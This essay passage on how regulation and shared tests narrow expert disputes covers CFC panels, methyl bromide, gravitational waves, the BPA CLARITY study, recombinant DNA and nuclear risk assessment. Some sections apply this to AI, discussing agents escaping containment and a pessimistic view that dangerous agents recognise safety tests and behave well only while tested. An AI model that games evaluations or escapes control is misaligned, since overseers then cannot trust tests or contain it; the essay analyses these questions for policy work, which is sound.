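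Industry had much more control over what anyone knew about the feasibility of replacing CFCs. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, spent some $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s. It identified several candidates and published its findings in 1980. DuPont and its British competitor ICI stopped this research in 1981, partly because the substitutes cost more than CFCs.

Outsiders could hardly verify what the industry said. In 1979, a year after the United States banned most CFC spray cans, the Rand Corporation and a committee of the National Academy of Sciences each estimated the largest cut in American CFC use that was possible at any price. Rand estimated 25 percent and the committee 50 percent, and both relied on industry surveys and interviews. Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, explains in "The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change"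 (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2002) that people who wanted larger cuts lacked the technical knowledge to rebut the industry's claims.

### What governments agreed in Montreal

In September 1986 DuPont came out in favour of an international limit on emissions. In its position statement, it still saw no immediate danger from current emissions, but it accepted that all the models predicted significant ozone loss if emissions grew to three to five times that level. It also thought companies could introduce substitutes in volume within about five years if they had an incentive, which neither the market nor regulation had given them.

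A 1987 official paper in the Reagan Library lists the American government's aims, which included a freeze on emissions, later cuts of perhaps 95 percent, and regular reviews of the science. Parts of the government were less sure. That March, officials were still asking in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Questions to Be Raised At DPC Meeting* (1987) how to match the limits to a "technologically feasible" introduction of substitutes. The European Community resisted strong controls, relying largely on data from its chemical companies. Benedick's delegation came across an official European instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer.

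Governments adopted the treaty on 16 September 1987. Rich countries would freeze their use of five CFCs and halve it by 1998, and poorer countries would have ten more years. Members could not import the chemicals from countries that stayed out. Governments would review the limits at least every four years, with advice from panels of experts.

The signatories agreed that the risk was serious enough to justify limits, but they did not agree that CFCs had already destroyed any ozone. According to Benedick, thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss over the middle latitudes. Most scientists regarded the Antarctic ozone hole as an anomaly that might have a natural cause, and the delegates agreed not to consider it, as Gareau (2010) recounts in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*. There was also no agreement on cuts of more than 50 percent. Falkner,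 in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, reports that in 1987 neither CFC producers nor the industries that used CFCs accepted that a complete phase-out was feasible.

### Why DuPont changed its position

When governments adopted the treaty, scientists were arguing fiercely over whether chemistry or air movement had caused the ozone hole. That day, a research plane flew south from Chile into the hole. As it entered, its instruments recorded about 500 times the normal level of chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine attacks ozone, while ozone fell sharply. The chemistry magazine C&EN (1988) published the data the following May.

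DuPont did not change its position immediately. On 22 February 1988, three senators challenged the company to honour a promise from the 1970s to stop making CFCs if they proved harmful. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists organised by NASA, published a review of all the earlier measurements. The panel found that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent since 1969, and it attributed the Antarctic ozone hole to CFCs.

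On 24 March Heckert wrote to the senators again, this time promising a total phase-out. According to a second Los Angeles Times report, *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, DuPont's own analysis now showed that the rate of ozone destruction would more than double over the next century under the treaty. The company gave no date for ending production but hoped to have alternatives for refrigeration within five years.

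These dates suggest that the new atmospheric evidence was the main trigger. DuPont's stated view of the science did not change in the treaty's first six months, but the company reversed it nine days after the panel reported. The evidence cannot fully explain the reversal, because most of the industries that used CFCs saw the same findings and kept defending the 50 percent limit. Falkner argues that the findings were not conclusive and that DuPont could have done the same. Benedick says they implicated CFCs "beyond dispute". Scientists meeting in the Netherlands that October confirmed the findings, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. Even so, Falkner is right that no measurement could force a company to give up a product with sales of $600 million a year.

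DuPont's commercial interest helps to explain why it was willing to. CFCs brought in only 2 percent of its revenue, at below-average profit margins. It patented a process for making the leading substitute in 1980, and Pielke reports that it applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time of the treaty. In 1988 the head of its CFC division saw an opportunity for "a billion-pound market". However, DuPont already had these interests on 4 March, when it refused the senators' request. The interests also depended on regulation, because few customers would pay more for a substitute while CFCs were cheap and legal. The political scientist Karen Litfin, whom Pielke quotes, called the relationship between substitutes and regulation "a chicken-and-egg situation".

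Peter Haas gives most of the credit to a transnational community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), which draws on more than 35 interviews, describes how they took the evidence to governments and manufacturers and helped them write their policies. By influencing the United States and DuPont, the community changed the choices open to everyone else. This account complements the one based on evidence, since somebody had to explain the measurements to executives. But it doesn't show how persuasive the scientists and officials would have been if the measurements had shown no ozone loss.

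The treaty did little to narrow the scientific dispute. NASA had organised the Ozone Trends Panel in June 1987, and the Antarctic expedition was under way before governments reached their final compromise. Both would probably have produced the same findings if the talks had failed. The treaty may have made the findings easier for DuPont to accept, because a company that already has to halve its production has less to lose by giving up the rest. That is a guess, and a single company isn't enough to test it.

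### How binding limits changed the advice

The treaty more plausibly narrowed the dispute over feasibility. Parson's explanation starts from the fact that the people who know most about replacing a chemical work for the companies that use it. Their time is valuable, and no company wants to spend it helping officials restrict its business. Industry advice on possible regulation is therefore usually either too vague to use or a defence of existing practice.

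The treaty's binding limit meant that companies had to find ways to use less CFCs. American firms had already taken them out of spray cans, the one large use that was easy to replace, so they now had to find cuts in refrigeration, foam and electronics. They also expected governments to tighten the limits. Competing electronics manufacturers suddenly needed to know how to clean circuit boards without CFCs.

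The treaty's technology panel, which began work late in 1988, let companies' engineers work on such problems together, with protection from antitrust law. Parson thinks that together they could solve more than even the largest firm could alone. The companies also got commercially useful information about which substitutes were succeeding, and their engineers got to work with some of the best in their field. In return, governments got specific and honest advice about what was possible.

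The treaty's other panels covered atmospheric science, the effects of ozone loss, and economics. Governments merged the economics panel with the technology panel after 1990. The technology panel had separate groups for refrigerants, solvents, foams and other uses. Most members came from companies that used the chemicals, and the rest from industry associations, governments, universities and campaign groups. According to Parson, the organisers kept CFC producers out until 1990 because negotiators distrusted them. Gareau instead says producers were barred from the main panel but allowed on its subcommittees. By 1998 the technology assessment involved 230 experts from 46 countries, according to UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports* (1999).

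The organisers chose people with overlapping knowledge but conflicting interests. A company selling a new solvent might exaggerate how well it worked, but the engineers who would have to use it had good reason to object.

Estimates of what was feasible rose quickly, and the limits followed. The limits in the table are those for rich countries.

| Year | Estimate of what was feasible | Next limit |
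|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Rand: cut US use by at most 25%. National Academy of Sciences: at most 50% | Halve use of five CFCs by 1998 (agreed in 1987) |
| 1989 | Technology panel: cut the five CFCs by over 95% by 2000 | Phase them out by 2000 (agreed in 1990) |
| 1991 | Technology and economics panel: eliminate virtually all CFC use between 1995 and 1997 | Phase out most CFCs by 1996 (agreed in 1992) |

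Companies often moved faster than the treaty required. The electronics industry had insisted that CFC-113 was essential for cleaning circuit boards. In 1988 AT&T and a small Florida company announced a replacement derived from citrus fruit, and other firms redesigned their processes so the boards did not need cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. Makers of refrigerators and air conditioners moved more slowly because they waited for the chemical companies to supply a replacement.

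New science also helped to tighten the limits. Lee Thomas, head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, cited the Ozone Trends Panel when he called in September 1988 for countries to go beyond the treaty, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported. But evidence of ozone loss could show only that deeper cuts were desirable, not how a manufacturer could clean circuit boards without ozone-depleting chemicals.

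Nobody surveyed the engineers before and after the treaty, so the evidence that their beliefs converged is indirect. Parson reports that nearly all the panel's conclusions were unanimous or close to it, and that outsiders rarely disputed them. When they did, they called the panel too timid about as often as too bold. The estimates in the table are also not strictly comparable, because the 1979 figures apply to the United States after it had banned most CFC spray cans, while the later ones include countries that still used them. Even so, easy cuts in spray cans cannot explain a rise to over 95 percent.

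Dugoua (2025), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, finds that the treaty increased research on substitutes and rejects the common story that they were readily available. Dugoua's 2021 working paper tracks 14 substitute molecules in patents and scientific articles and compares them with molecules that had similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. Mentions of the substitutes were flat before 1987. Afterwards, relative to the comparison group, patents rose by 400 percent and articles by 500 percent, or by 135 and 180 percent with a different statistical method. The increase in patents was gradual, which suggests that companies were doing new work. If they had been hiding finished substitutes, they would probably have filed a burst of patents as soon as the treaty made these valuable.

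Dugoua's comparison can't fully separate the treaty's effect from that of the March 1988 findings, because the increases became statistically significant only in 1989 for patents and 1990 for articles. It does show that the experts were learning new things, not just disclosing what they already knew. Chemists had known of the molecules for decades, but someone still had to test whether they were toxic and adapt equipment to use them. The treaty therefore changed what was feasible as well as what people said about it. Parson considers this a strength of technology panels, since people who look for ways to make cuts may also make larger cuts possible.

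The panel's advice did not always go against industry. Some of the first substitutes for CFCs, called HCFCs, also damaged ozone, though less. In 1995 the panel advised that phasing out HCFCs by 2015 was technically feasible but would be unjustifiably expensive. Governments chose 2020, with ten more years for servicing old equipment. Environmental groups complained that this suited the companies that had invested in HCFCs.

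### Methyl bromide

Under the same treaty, experts went on disagreeing about methyl bromide, a gas growers use to sterilise soil before planting strawberries and tomatoes. It too destroys ozone, and governments added it to the treaty in 1992. They set up a committee of technical experts like the ones for CFCs, but this time producers sat on it from the beginning. According to Gareau, none of these producers planned to sell a substitute. Jonathan Banks, who co-chaired the committee, said they therefore had "no business interest in alternatives".

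In 1995 most of the committee's members thought a 50 percent cut in methyl bromide by 2001 was feasible. Some of the others thought it could be eliminated by then, and some thought a cut of only a few percent was possible. The committee's leaders said they met obstruction of the kind they had expected from CFC producers in 1989. They had never experienced it from those producers once they joined.

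Even when the committee reached conclusions, governments could avoid acting on them. It reported in 1998 that alternatives existed for 95 percent of uses and that no crop needed methyl bromide. But the rules for exemptions were much looser than those for CFCs. To keep using a CFC, a country had to show that the use was critical for health, safety or the functioning of society. For methyl bromide, it only had to decide for itself that going without would cause "a significant market disruption".

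American strawberry growers feared losing sales to China and Europe. In 2003 the United States warned that refusing its request for exemptions could "shatter the fragile coalition" at home that supported the treaty. Other governments reluctantly allowed American strawberry and tomato growers almost 10,000 tonnes for 2005, the year the phase-out was supposed to be complete. American exemptions fell to just over 5,000 tonnes by 2007, so the rule reduced use. But by 2009 the United States had more than 90 percent of the world total, and the committee was still split over whether strawberry growers had any workable alternative.

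Experts also disagreed about the cost. The American case relied on research, partly funded by the California Strawberry Commission, that predicted serious losses for some growers. Another economist calculated that growers would bear only a fraction of the costs the government had claimed.

Growers' incentives were almost the reverse of those in electronics. An engineer who found a way to clean circuit boards without CFCs solved an employer's problem, but a grower who proved that a substitute worked could lose an exemption. Honest disagreement may also be more common in farming, since a treatment that works in one field can fail in another with different soil. A single comparison can't show how much each factor mattered, but it shows that a binding rule and a panel of experts are not enough on their own.

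### What an AI rule would need

In AI, the feasibility dispute is about whether developers can keep powerful systems under control at a reasonable cost. A rule modelled on the ozone treaty might help experts agree on that. They would not learn from it how likely an uncontrolled system is to cause a catastrophe, just as no one learned from the treaty what was happening above Antarctica.

Companies would first have to believe that the rule would last. Parson found that when companies thought they could block further controls, they did not take part seriously and the resulting reports were weak. If Larch, the imaginary AI company, expects to defeat next year's tighter limit on escapes, it has little reason to lend its best engineers to a panel. It might also move its work to a country without the rule. The ozone treaty restricted trade with non-members to discourage such moves.

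Larch would also need a way to profit from complying. If the law let it sell any agent that stays inside its network, a better method of containment would be valuable to Larch, as a better coolant was to DuPont. But if the law banned agents above a certain level of ability and Larch had nothing else to sell, it would be more like a producer of methyl bromide, and its experts would have a strong reason to argue that the limit is unnecessary or impossible to meet. Generous exemptions would have a similar effect, especially if a government could grant them to its own companies.

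The hardest condition to meet may be finding people who know enough to challenge the developers but have different interests. Companies that bought CFCs understood their own refrigerators and circuit boards, so the first technology panel could manage without the producers. A hospital that buys Larch's agent can judge how to limit its access to patient records, but the hospital knows little about how Larch trained the agent. A panel would probably need engineers from competing developers, and Parson warns that companies withhold information when a panel's conclusions could decide the fate of their own technologies. CFC producers avoided some of this secrecy by pooling their toxicity tests while competing over the products. AI developers could perhaps share containment methods, unless those methods revealed too much about how their models worked.

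Success was also easier to recognise with CFCs. Governments could count the tonnes that companies produced, and an engineer could tell whether a circuit board was clean. An AI agent that has never escaped may be under control, or it may not yet have found a gap in its safeguards. A panel could therefore agree on what each safeguard costs and still disagree about whether it works.

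## When a shared test settles a dispute and when it does not

An engineer could see whether a circuit board was clean, but most tests of danger leave more room for argument. Two experts can watch the same test, accept that the testers were honest, and still draw opposite conclusions, because one takes the result as evidence of a hazard and the other as evidence of a poor test. A shared test is therefore most likely to settle a dispute when the experts have agreed beforehand on what each possible result would mean.

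### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins studied this problem by interviewing physicists who were searching for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that Einstein's theory of gravity predicts. In 1969 Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland announced that he had detected them with large aluminium bars. Other physicists built similar bars and found nothing. To tell whether a detector worked, they had to know whether there were waves for it to detect, but they could find that out only with a working detector. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress, and argued in *Changing Order* (1985) that experimental data alone cannot break it.

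Weber's critics tried to settle the dispute by calibration, feeding an instrument a known signal to see whether it responds. They sent artificial pulses into the bars, and their own equipment detected the pulses better than Weber's did. Weber replied that real gravitational waves might have a different shape. Critics also found errors in his analysis, including a supposed match between two recordings whose clocks were four hours apart, and by the mid-1970s hardly anyone else in the field believed his claim. The philosopher Allan Franklin argues, against Collins, that the calibration and the errors gave physicists good reasons to reject the claim. That seems right in Weber's case. But calibration persuades only people who accept the artificial signal as a fair substitute for the real one, which Weber never did.

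The physicists who later ran LIGO, a set of far more sensitive American detectors, prepared better. They let a few colleagues secretly insert fake signals, and everyone else had to judge each signal before learning whether it was real. In September 2010 a convincing signal appeared. The team analysed it for six months and drafted a paper before learning that it was fake. This showed that the instruments and the analysis could find a wave of the expected kind. When a real wave arrived in September 2015, physicists had already agreed on what a signal should look like and how unlikely a false alarm had to be, and very few of them disputed the result.

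### Two readings of the same result

The two imaginary experts eventually came to agree after failed escape tests because they shared a view of how likely a dangerous or a harmless model was to fail. Suppose instead that they both start by estimating a 10 percent chance that current kinds of agents would evade human control, but disagree about the test.

The optimist thinks a model will pass 45 percent of the time if the danger is real and 90 percent of the time if it is not, so a pass is half as likely if the danger is real (a likelihood ratio of 0.5). The pessimist thinks a model will pass 95 percent of the time if the danger is real, because dangerous agents would recognise the test and behave well. If the danger is not real, the pessimist expects a model to pass only 76 percent of the time, because harmless agents will sometimes blunder through the gap in the network while trying to finish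 their task. For the pessimist, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1.25.

| Passed tests | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 12.2% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 25.3% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 50.9% |

Both experts apply Bayes' rule correctly, yet each time the agent passes the test, their log-odds move 0.92 further apart. A failure would alarm the optimist but reassure the pessimist, who thinks a truly dangerous agent would not get caught.

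Even a large number of tests may not reveal whose theory is right. Suppose that 1,000 models take the test and 930 pass. The optimist expects 90 percent of harmless models and 45 percent of dangerous ones to pass, and so is almost certain that there is no danger. The pessimist expects 76 percent of harmless models and 95 percent of dangerous ones to pass, and so is almost certain that there is. Yet their forecasts for the next model are close, with the optimist giving it a 90 percent chance of passing and the pessimist 95 percent.

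These two experts have very different theories of the test, but much smaller doubts about how to interpret evidence can also cause lasting disagreement. Older theorems showed that people who see the same endless series of informative signals will end up agreeing, whatever their starting beliefs, if they know how often each signal occurs in each possible state of the world. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) proves that this result can fail when people are even slightly unsure of those frequencies. However small the uncertainty, it can take a form under which both people are nearly certain that they will end up with substantially different beliefs.

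Suppose both experts are almost sure that harmless models pass 90 percent of the time and dangerous ones 45 percent, but the true pass rate is 88 percent. Fifty tests would be too few to reveal the two-point gap. After a million, chance could not explain it, and each expert would have to decide whether harmless models pass slightly less often than expected or dangerous ones pass much more often. Neither expected to face that question, and they may answer it very differently.

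The result depends on how people treat surprises. Disagreement can last if they think a large departure from the expected rate is rare but possible, but in the paper's main example agreement survives if they think it is vanishingly unlikely, as a bell curve implies. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that two people's beliefs can come very close for long periods before they separate, so a dispute may look settled and then reopen as the measurements get finer. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a survey of the field, works through a simple version in which the final beliefs differ whatever the data turn out to be. These are theoretical results about endless data. Real experts have far less data, but unlike the people in the model, they can also examine the test itself.

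### One set of rats for both sides

American scientists tried hard to avoid this problem in a dispute over bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in hard plastics and the linings of food cans. BPA weakly imitates the hormone estrogen. In 2003 and 2004, 93 percent of Americans aged six and over had detectable amounts in their urine, according to the National Toxicology Program's *CLARITY-BPA Program*. The amounts were small, and the FDA estimates that people take in less than 1 microgram per kilogram of body weight a day.

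Regulators mostly relied on guideline studies of BPA, which follow internationally agreed procedures, use many animals, and measure standard outcomes such as organ weights and tumours. The FDA considered BPA safe on that evidence. University scientists ran smaller studies with newer methods, looking for subtler changes in the brain, the ovaries and other organs, and many reported harm at low doses. Each group had reasons to discount the other's work, because the studies differed in their animals, laboratories and measurements.

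Jerry Heindel, then an administrator at the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS), proposed that both groups study the same rats. Williams reports in *A Landmark Study On BPA Leaves Scientists at Odds* that Heindel doubted a regulator would risk having its earlier conclusions proved wrong. But the FDA agreed, and the project, CLARITY-BPA, began in 2012. It cost $30 million, according to Environmental Health News.

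*NIEHS/FDA CLARITY-BPA research program update* (Heindel, Newbold and colleagues, 2015) describes the design. All the rats lived in an FDA laboratory in Arkansas, which started with 600 males and 600 females for breeding. Staff gave pregnant rats BPA through a tube from the sixth day of pregnancy, and dosed the pups directly from the day after birth. Each BPA group received one of five daily doses, spaced tenfold apart from 2.5 to 25,000 micrograms per kilogram. In some groups the dosing stopped at weaning, and in others it continued for life. Other rats received ethinyl estradiol, the estrogen in many contraceptive pills, as a calibration because it was known to be active. Each BPA group in the two-year part of the study had 46 to 50 rats of each sex.

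FDA scientists ran the core study, a guideline study with some additions. Fourteen university teams received animals or tissue from the same litters and did not know which samples came from dosed rats until they had finished measuring. The university scientists had also helped set the protocols, according to *Consortium-Based Science*, an early account of the project. Neither group could easily blame a disagreement on different rats, different laboratories or a biased observer.

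### How regulators and academics read the results

The draft of the core study, released on 23 February 2018, reported "minimal effects". The same day, the FDA's Stephen Ostroff said in *Statement from Stephen Ostroff M.D., Deputy Commissioner for Foods and Veterinary Medicine* (2018) that an initial review supported the agency's view that authorised uses of BPA were safe. Outside experts had not yet reviewed the draft, and nobody had combined it with the university results. An official of the American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's trade association, called the core study a "capstone" in *New US Government Research Strongly Supports BPA Safety*.

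The final version found scattered differences between dosed rats and controls. These did not grow with the dose, and they seldom appeared both in rats dosed until weaning and in rats dosed for life. The core study therefore concluded that BPA probably had not caused most of them. It said BPA might have caused some changes in the female reproductive tract and the male pituitary gland, but only at 25,000 micrograms. The rats given the higher dose of estradiol showed several clear effects.

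University investigators interpreted their own results very differently. *Data integration, analysis, and interpretation of eight academic CLARITY-BPA studies* (Heindel et al., 2020) reports harm to the brain, prostate, urinary tract, ovary, mammary gland and heart. Many effects appeared at the lowest dose, 2.5 micrograms, and many were non-monotonic, meaning they did not rise steadily with the dose.

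The main disagreement was over those irregular patterns. Under the FDA's criteria, a harmful effect should clearly increase with the dose and appear in both sexes. Zoeller, Birnbaum and colleagues (2023), in *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority*, object that hormones do not behave like this. A drug that imitates a reproductive hormone can stimulate fertility in women at a low dose and shut down testosterone production in men with prostate cancer at a high one, and ovarian cancer can't appear in both sexes. If they are right, an effect at 2.5 micrograms that disappears at 250 is what one would expect of a chemical that imitates a hormone, though a conventional toxicologist would attribute the same pattern to chance.

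It was reasonable to suspect chance, because the core study made hundreds of measurements, and 500 independent comparisons at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce about 25 false positives even if BPA had no effect. Some toxicologists also thought low-dose effects were biologically implausible. *Advancing human health risk assessment* (Lanzoni, Castoldi and colleagues, 2019) describes a calculation that BPA in pregnant women occupies about 100,000 times fewer estrogen receptors than the main natural estrogens do. Zoeller and his co-authors would answer that BPA also acts on other hormone systems.

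Both approaches can protect a belief from evidence. A regulator who requires effects to increase steadily with dose rules out some kinds of hormonal effect before looking at the data. A scientist who accepts any irregular pattern as a sign of hormonal action can mistake noise for confirmation, unless they said in advance which dose would affect which organ.

The disagreement is clearest over one result. Female rats given the lowest dose until weaning had more mammary cancer at two years than the controls did. Ostroff said an increase in mammary tumours in one group might merit further research. The FDA's scientists gave it little weight, partly because untreated rats in earlier experiments had often developed such tumours. *Misuse of Historical Controls in CLARITY-BPA* (Vandenberg, Prins and colleagues, 2019) rejects that comparison and suggests that the earlier rats developed tumours because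 they had been contaminated with BPA and similar chemicals.

### Complaints about the rats

Academic critics, including Frederick vom Saal, who led one of the university studies, also found fault with the experiment itself. They said that this strain of rat responds weakly to estrogen, that daily dosing through a tube causes stress that can hide a hormone's effects, and that BPA had got into the control animals.

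Heindel and colleagues had explained the choice of rat strain and the decision to dose pups directly in 2015. Earlier work had shown that the strain responds to estrogens. Rat mothers pass little BPA to their pups in milk, so only direct dosing could give each pup a precise amount. Human babies also swallow BPA that leaches from containers.

The complaint about contamination had some basis. In a 90-day study that preceded CLARITY-BPA, untreated rats had about as much BPA in their blood as rats on the lowest dose. In CLARITY-BPA, 8 of 10 control females that had shared rooms with rats on an extra, very high dose had detectable BPA. So did 3 of 46 blood samples from controls kept away from that dose. The organisers said that two of these samples were close to their instruments' detection limit and that the third was mislabelled. That makes widespread contamination unlikely, but a critic who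 expects tiny amounts to do harm has reason to worry about amounts too small to detect.

Collins's regress applies here. Someone who already believes that low doses are harmful has reason to doubt rats that show no harm, while someone who thinks low doses are harmless does not. The estradiol groups should have helped. *Scientific discrepancies in European regulatory proposals on endocrine disruptors*, a paper by toxicologists, defends the core study by stressing that estradiol had clear effects in the same animals while low doses of BPA had no consistent ones. But the lower estradiol dose had no effect on the ovaries in one of the university studies, so a critic could still call the rats insensitive.

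The participants had planned to write a joint final report. Environmental Health News' *The CLARITY Study* reported that all of them had to approve it, and warned that the project had returned to the polarised position it was meant to overcome. In 2018 the National Toxicology Program's *Report on the Peer Review of the Draft NTP Research Report* still promised integrated conclusions for the following year. In October 2021 the program instead published the *NTP Research Report on the Consortium Linking Academic and Regulatory Insights* (2021), whose subtitle calls it a compendium of published findings. NIEHS (2021) acknowledged that the report's authors had made all the data public but "did not reach agreement" on how the findings fitted together.

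The two groups had agreed on the doses, the animals and the blinding, but not on what would count as harm or whether an effect at one low dose would count. They could have written down, for example, that an increase in tumours at the lowest dose would count if a second batch of rats showed it too.

### The European ban

The European Commission had asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to reassess BPA and to take CLARITY-BPA into account, as EFSA's *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health* records. In April 2023 EFSA cut the daily intake it considers safe by a factor of 20,000, to 0.2 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. It based this figure on other animal research that had linked very low doses to an increase in Th-17 cells, immune cells involved in inflammation.

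The European Medicines Agency formally disagreed, arguing that nobody had shown that an increase in these cells causes disease and that CLARITY-BPA had found no such effect. EFSA replied that CLARITY-BPA had never measured it. The $30 million experiment had thus left out the measurement that was decisive in Europe. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment also dissented and proposed a limit 1,000 times higher than EFSA's. Zoeller and colleagues, several of whom had led CLARITY-BPA studies, supported EFSA.

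In December 2024 the Commission banned BPA from most materials that touch food, and the transition period for most products ended in July 2026. This was closure in McMullin's sense, because manufacturers had to change their cans even though the experts still held their earlier views.

In August 2025, Badding, Aly and Sondenheimer reanalysed the core study in *Determining a NOAEL for the consortium linking academic and regulatory insights* and concluded that even 25,000 micrograms had not harmed the rats. A trade group of BPA producers paid for the work, and the three came from a consultancy and from Covestro, a plastics manufacturer. Some of their points are still good. Rats given the top dose until weaning had ovaries averaging 136 milligrams, against 157 for their controls. But the controls in the lifelong part of the study averaged only 140, so the 157 may have been unusually high, and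 rats given the top dose for life showed no reduction.

Regulators commonly divide a harmless dose in animals by 100 to allow for differences between species and between people. Dividing the figure that Badding and colleagues propose by 100 would give a safe human dose of 250 micrograms, more than a million times EFSA's limit. The scientists' published positions give little sign that CLARITY-BPA changed their minds, but no one surveyed them before and after it, so some may have changed their minds privately.

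### Recombinant DNA

Biologists had more success with a dispute that began in the early 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg put off the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments.

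About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. They could not say how large the risk was, but they agreed to match the precautions to the suspected danger. The mildest experiments could be done in ordinary laboratories, while the most worrying would need sealed ones. The precautions also included using weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. The participants deliberately left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes.

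In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, turned this approach into detailed guidelines. Scientists who broke them could lose their grants, as Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, did after trying an unapproved form of gene therapy on two patients in 1980. The guidelines worked much like a binding rule for anyone who depended on federal money, but private companies could ignore them.

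The guidelines based each experiment's precautions on what might go wrong, so researchers needed evidence about the risks. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had called for stricter limits in 1974, spent many months building a strain of *E. coli* too weak to survive in the gut. He found that K-12, the standard laboratory strain, already survived very poorly there. In April 1977 he wrote to the director of NIH that putting foreign DNA into such bacteria posed no danger to people. His letter is good evidence that he had changed his mind, because he had been worried, had no obvious need to recant, and could name the findings that persuaded him. Two months later, at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists in infectious disease agreed that researchers could not turn K-12 into an epidemic strain by inserting DNA.

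Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues at NIH then tested a case chosen to make infection likely. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into *E. coli* and gave the live bacteria to mice. If the feared route of infection existed, the mice should have caught the virus, but they did not. The researchers had to work in a laboratory with the highest level of containment, which delayed the experiment. They published the results in March 1979.

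NIH relaxed the guidelines in December 1978 and again in 1980, when most work with K-12 moved to the lowest level of containment. By 1982 few restrictions remained on ordinary experiments, and most molecular biologists, including Berg, thought their early fears had been exaggerated. Decades of such experiments have caused no known epidemic.

Some critics never accepted this reading. The biologists Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in *Nature* in 1979 that the polyoma experiments had left some risks untested. They pointed out that some of the recombinant material did infect mice when researchers injected it in purified form, though NIH's scientists emphasised that it was far less infectious than the virus. Other critics complained that the Falmouth meeting had answered a narrow question, because a weakened strain that cannot cause an epidemic might still pass its new genes to hardier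 bacteria in the gut, or make a harmful protein there. The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that biologists had reduced a broad debate to the hazards of one bacterium, and that commercial competition had sped up the relaxation.

The dates partly support Wright, since the first relaxation came before the mouse results appeared in print. Biologists also had a strong interest in concluding that their work was safe, and they had lobbied hard against proposed federal laws. But self-interest alone does not explain why they began by stopping their own experiments, or why Curtiss changed his mind while trying to make the precautions work. The evidence probably narrowed the dispute about K-12 among molecular biologists, but it did much less to narrow their dispute with people who had other worries.

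### Nuclear power

Engineers on both sides of the argument over nuclear power came to use the same method but still reached different conclusions. In the early 1970s nobody could estimate the chance of a major reactor accident from experience, because there had been too few reactors. The US government asked Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to calculate it. The resulting Reactor Safety Study appeared in October 1975.

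Rasmussen's team broke each possible accident into steps and estimated the probability of each step, a technique now known as probabilistic risk assessment. Suppose a plant loses its outside electricity once every 10 years and has two backup generators, each of which fails one time in 100 when needed. If the generators fail independently, both will fail one time in 10,000, and the plant will lose all its power about once in 100,000 years. But suppose a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, such as a flood, that disables both generators. Both will then fail about one time in 1,000, and the estimated risk of losing all power rises tenfold, to about once in 10,000 years.

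The study put the chance that a reactor's core would melt at about 1 in 20,000 a year, and concluded that most such accidents would harm few people. Its summary compared the danger to the public from 100 reactors with that from meteorites, and supporters of nuclear power publicised the comparison. Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, said the study underestimated human error and shared failures. Both had occurred in March 1975, when a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, checking for air leaks with a candle, started a fire that disabled several safety systems at once.

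The Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis. Its seven members included Frank von Hippel, a prominent critic of the nuclear industry, and a researcher from the electricity companies' institute. In September 1978 they jointly reported that the method was sound and that regulators should use it more. They also found that the study had "greatly understated" its uncertainty, and they could not tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

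Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. The Reactor Safety Study had identified small leaks and operators' mistakes as important sources of risk, while regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. Investigators recommended wider use of the study's method. In 1988 the commission asked every American plant to use it to search for its own weak points, and in 1995 it adopted a policy of using risk assessment throughout its work.

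Critics of nuclear power adopted risk assessment too. In a 2000 report, David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists criticized nuclear plants' risk studies for leaving out some kinds of failure. He was arguing for doing risk assessment properly, whereas a critic in 1975 might have rejected the whole approach. People who disagree about nuclear power can now often agree on which pump or cable is a plant's weakest point, and have it replaced.

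Critics and supporters still disagree about the overall risk. By 2011 the world's power reactors had operated for a combined total of about 14,500 years. At the rate Rasmussen's team estimated, one meltdown per reactor every 20,000 years, less than one would be expected in that time. There had been at least five, one each at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, where a tsunami flooded the backup generators. A critic can conclude that the estimate was far too low. A supporter can answer that Rasmussen's team studied two American plants, that no American regulator would have licensed Chernobyl's design, and that one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. The critic can reply that the Fukushima reactors resembled one of those two plants, and that critics had warned about multiple failures with a common cause. Much of the wider dispute is about radioactive waste,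 cost and the spread of nuclear weapons, which calculations of equipment failure cannot settle.

### What the successful tests had in common

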